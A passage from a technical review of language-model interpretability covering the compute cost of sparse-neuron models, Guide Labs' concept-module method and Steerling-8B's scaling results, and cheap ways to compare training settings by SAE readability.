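Per layer, attention has about 4 × 256² weights and the feed-forward part has 2M × 256². In units of 256², the two models have

ordinary: 4 + 2 × 4 = 12

sparse: 4 + 2 × 32 = 68

Both models trained on the same number of tokens, and compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. The gain of 26 percentage points at equal loss therefore takes about 5.7 times as much compute. This estimate leaves out the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the attention scores, which use the same compute in both models, so including them would lower the ratio. It also leaves out the work of finding the eight strongest neurons.

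Software that skipped inactive neurons could use much less compute. It would still have to calculate the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, but it would skip most of the output calculation and the backward pass. A weight normally takes one unit of work in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so training would take 3 × 4 + 32 = 44 units, only 1.2 times the ordinary model's 3 × 12 = 36. On real chips, scattered memory access would probably reduce the saving.

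Even 5.7 times is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse models, but the two approaches don't provide the same information. A good description of a neuron covers when it is active, whereas a complete circuit also shows how the network uses it. Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each explained the prediction for a single prompt rather than a whole task.

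They also fitted the loss of all 35 models as

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, a model that cuts its active neurons from 64 to 8 needs only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the same loss. This is encouraging for larger models, but every model used to fit the formula had the same small width and was trained on the same simple stories.

Extra neurons seemed to help even without the constraint. In ordinary models, increasing M from 1 to 32 raised the description score from 56.5% to 66.7% and also lowered the loss. So lowering the loss doesn't always reduce readability, at least when a model gets more capacity.

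### Guide Labs' claim that interpretability improves with scale

Guide Labs, a company evaluating its own method, makes the most optimistic claim about larger models. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models trained with the method separate concepts more cleanly, and that more training data brings the concepts closer to their human labels. The details are in its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026).

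The method adds a concept module between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. The module rewrites the final vector as

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 labels, which an automated system attached to the training text. The discovered concepts are directions that the model learns without labels. Because the unembedding matrix is linear, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the remainder. Additional losses train the model to detect the labelled concepts, leave little in the remainder, and keep the known and discovered parts independent.

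Madsen and colleagues trained models across three orders of magnitude of compute. All four measures they tracked improved with compute: concept detection, independence, the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, and the match between a concept's label and the tokens it promotes, as rated by a language model. The training losses directly target the first three, so the improvement in the fourth, which no loss directly rewards, is more interesting. The fourth improved mainly with more data.

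None of these measures shows whether features inside the transformer became sparser or easier for an SAE to find. The technical report says that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but there are far more concepts than dimensions, so some vectors must overlap. The roughly 100,000 discovered concepts share a 256-dimensional space, so at least two of their vectors must have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 or more in absolute value (the Welch bound).

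The detection score is also hard to interpret. The largest model, Steerling-8B, has a detection loss of 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. If seven of the 33,000 concepts were present, assigning each concept a probability of 7 in 33,000 would also give a loss of about 0.002. An earlier account by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, used a different detection score, which stayed flat as models grew.

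Predictions from the smaller models were accurate for three of the measures. For independence, where lower values are better, how the result compares with the prediction depends on the formula used. Steerling-8B scored 1.55. The fit to total compute predicted 2.16, and Guide Labs presents the result as better than predicted. A second fit, which treats model size and data separately and explains more of the variation, predicted 0.62. By that standard, the known and discovered concepts were more entangled than expected.

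How the independence loss changed during training is another reason for caution. It stayed low for most of the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. The value of 1.55 was apparently measured after a further 150 billion tokens of training with a revised recipe. Madsen and colleagues attribute the late rise to two training schedules, and they had not seen it in their small test runs.

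Training for readable features appears to reduce performance only modestly. The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect. In Guide Labs' smaller runs, models with and without the module improved at similar rates.

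*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. In an outside test, Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) tried to make it recognise medical emergencies by changing the concepts associated with them. Their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 missed emergencies and made 29 correct answers wrong.

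Madsen and colleagues themselves found that, after the main training run, about a third of the tested concepts never responded to steering, and they later added steering to the training. It isn't clear which version Basu and colleagues tested. Their result concerns control rather than readability, but it shows that a labelled concept may not be useful for controlling the model's behaviour.

Guide Labs used standard values for weight decay, learning rate and batch size, so its results can't show whether those settings help or hinder readable features.

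### Ordinary settings as a cheaper middle course

A laboratory could also keep its usual architecture and use readability to choose between settings with nearly the same loss. Such settings are often available. Once the weight decay was right, Bergsma and colleagues saw little difference between batch sizes, and Xin saw little between constant and scaled decay. Choosing the slightly worse setting for its readability would sacrifice very little compared with the methods above.

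The benefit is unknown, however, because nobody has trained SAEs on language models that differ only in these settings. Laboratories could find out using the many small models they already train to choose their settings. They could take the runs whose losses differ by no more than those of repeated runs with the same settings, save activations from several layers, and train SAEs on them.

This would take little additional compute. For example, training a test model with a billion parameters and a width of 2,048 on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, at about 6 per parameter per token. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 134 million parameters, so training ten of them on a billion tokens each takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Collecting the activations adds 2 × 10¹⁸, bringing the total to about 8% of the test run's compute. If the test runs use 1% as much compute as the final model,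 as in Kim and colleagues' work, the addition is less than 0.1% of the final run's compute.

Reconstruction error alone would be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found a model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on a layer of their sparse model, where they knew the direction each neuron writes, and gave it the correct number of latents and of active latents. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.465. Random directions would score about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

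A better test would include features that the laboratory knows in advance. For example, it could add made-up facts to the training text at different frequencies, as Wang and colleagues did with biographies, and check whether the SAEs have separate latents for the rare ones. It should also record the variance along each activation direction, the recovered cross-entropy and the number of dead latents, using several SAEs per model and activations scaled to the same size. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning, so the laboratory would need to compare these too.

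Selecting settings by one score also risks improving the score without making the model easier to understand, a problem hisku describes for training penalties. Keeping some measures out of the selection would help detect this. The laboratory would then have to repeat the comparison at several widths to see whether the same settings still perform best. Steerling-8B's late rise in entanglement is a good reason to keep measuring during the final run, while there is still time to change a schedule.
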